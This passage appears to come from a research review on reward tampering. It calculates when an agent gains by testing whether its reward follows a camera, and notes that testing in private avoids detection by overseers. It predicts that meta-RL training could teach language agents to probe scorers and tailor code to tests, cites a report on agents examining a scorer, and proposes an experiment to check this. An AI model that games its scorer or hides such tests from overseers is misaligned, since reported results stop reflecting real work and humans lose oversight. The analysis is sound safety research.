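The value-of-information calculation shows that the test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it very unlikely that reward follows the camera. Suppose the box normally shows 0.7, the test loses the agent 0.1 of reward, and the agent gives a 1% probability to reward following the camera. If reward does follow the camera, the agent can gain 0.3 on every later step. The expected gain is 0.003 per step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 33 steps remain.

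Oversight can reverse this result. If someone who notices the test would end the agent's rewards, a detection probability above about 0.4% makes the test not worth running, however many steps remain. The argument therefore depends on the test not risking much reward, which is more likely if the agent can test in private or if nobody reacts.

Cohen and Hutter argued in their earlier paper that pessimism would help here too. A pure Bayesian agent gains by testing whether tampering works, because it can return to its intended task if tampering fails. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations judges tampering by the less favourable one, under which tampering earns little. They call this argument informal and don't claim that it is conclusive. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a different design, current-RF optimization, in which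 the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, so changing the function brings no benefit. Putting paper in front of a camera is a separate problem, because it changes the function's input without changing the function.

It is unclear how far the argument applies to trained networks. LawZero's *Michael Cohen*, a short profile, limits Cohen's result to algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world, and notes that it depends on several assumptions. Most of the networks in the preceding sections do not plan this way. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, lists the question of whether trained systems optimize reward. A network may repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned reward in training without pursuing reward itself.

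For a meta-trained network, much depends on the training tasks. If the box and the camera agreed in every task, testing them never increased reward, so training didn't favour learning to test them. But if the scorer could be fooled in 10% of training tasks, with the same losses and gains as above, the expected gain from a test would make up for the reward it sacrificed after four more steps. Reward training would then favour probing the scorer just as it favours trying an unknown arm. The network wouldn't need an explicit plan or any concept of reward to learn this.

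### Two readings of the evidence

Current language models often explore too little, which suggests that unwanted experiments are not yet the main concern. Guiomar and colleagues found that models chose poor samples even when sampling carried no penalty, and a system that neglects such information seems unlikely to accept a penalty to test its scorer. Such a system may also commit to its first guess about what a user wants. However, most evidence of weak exploration comes from small or older models in simple tasks.

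The other reading starts from methods that correct this weakness. One is LaMer, from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, which gives early attempts credit for later success. An attempt can earn this credit by revealing facts about the task or about how it is scored. In MineSweeper, a failed attempt can reveal where the mines are. In a programming task, it can reveal which tests the scorer runs, and tailoring the next program to those tests may raise its score as much as writing a better program would. LaMer's experiments did not test for this behaviour, so it remains a prediction from the training objective.

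The two readings are compatible because one describes how models explore now and the other describes what further training could change. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents showed a strong interest in how a scorer worked. That interest suggests that training had taught the agents the value of this information, but doesn't establish it.

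Researchers could test this prediction by training two copies of an agent on repeated attempts at the same tasks, varying how the scorer works from task to task. Training would credit the first copy's actions for rewards in both the current and later attempts, and the second copy's only for rewards in the current attempt. If the incentive analysis is right, the first copy should probe the scorer more, and the difference should disappear when every task uses the same scorer.
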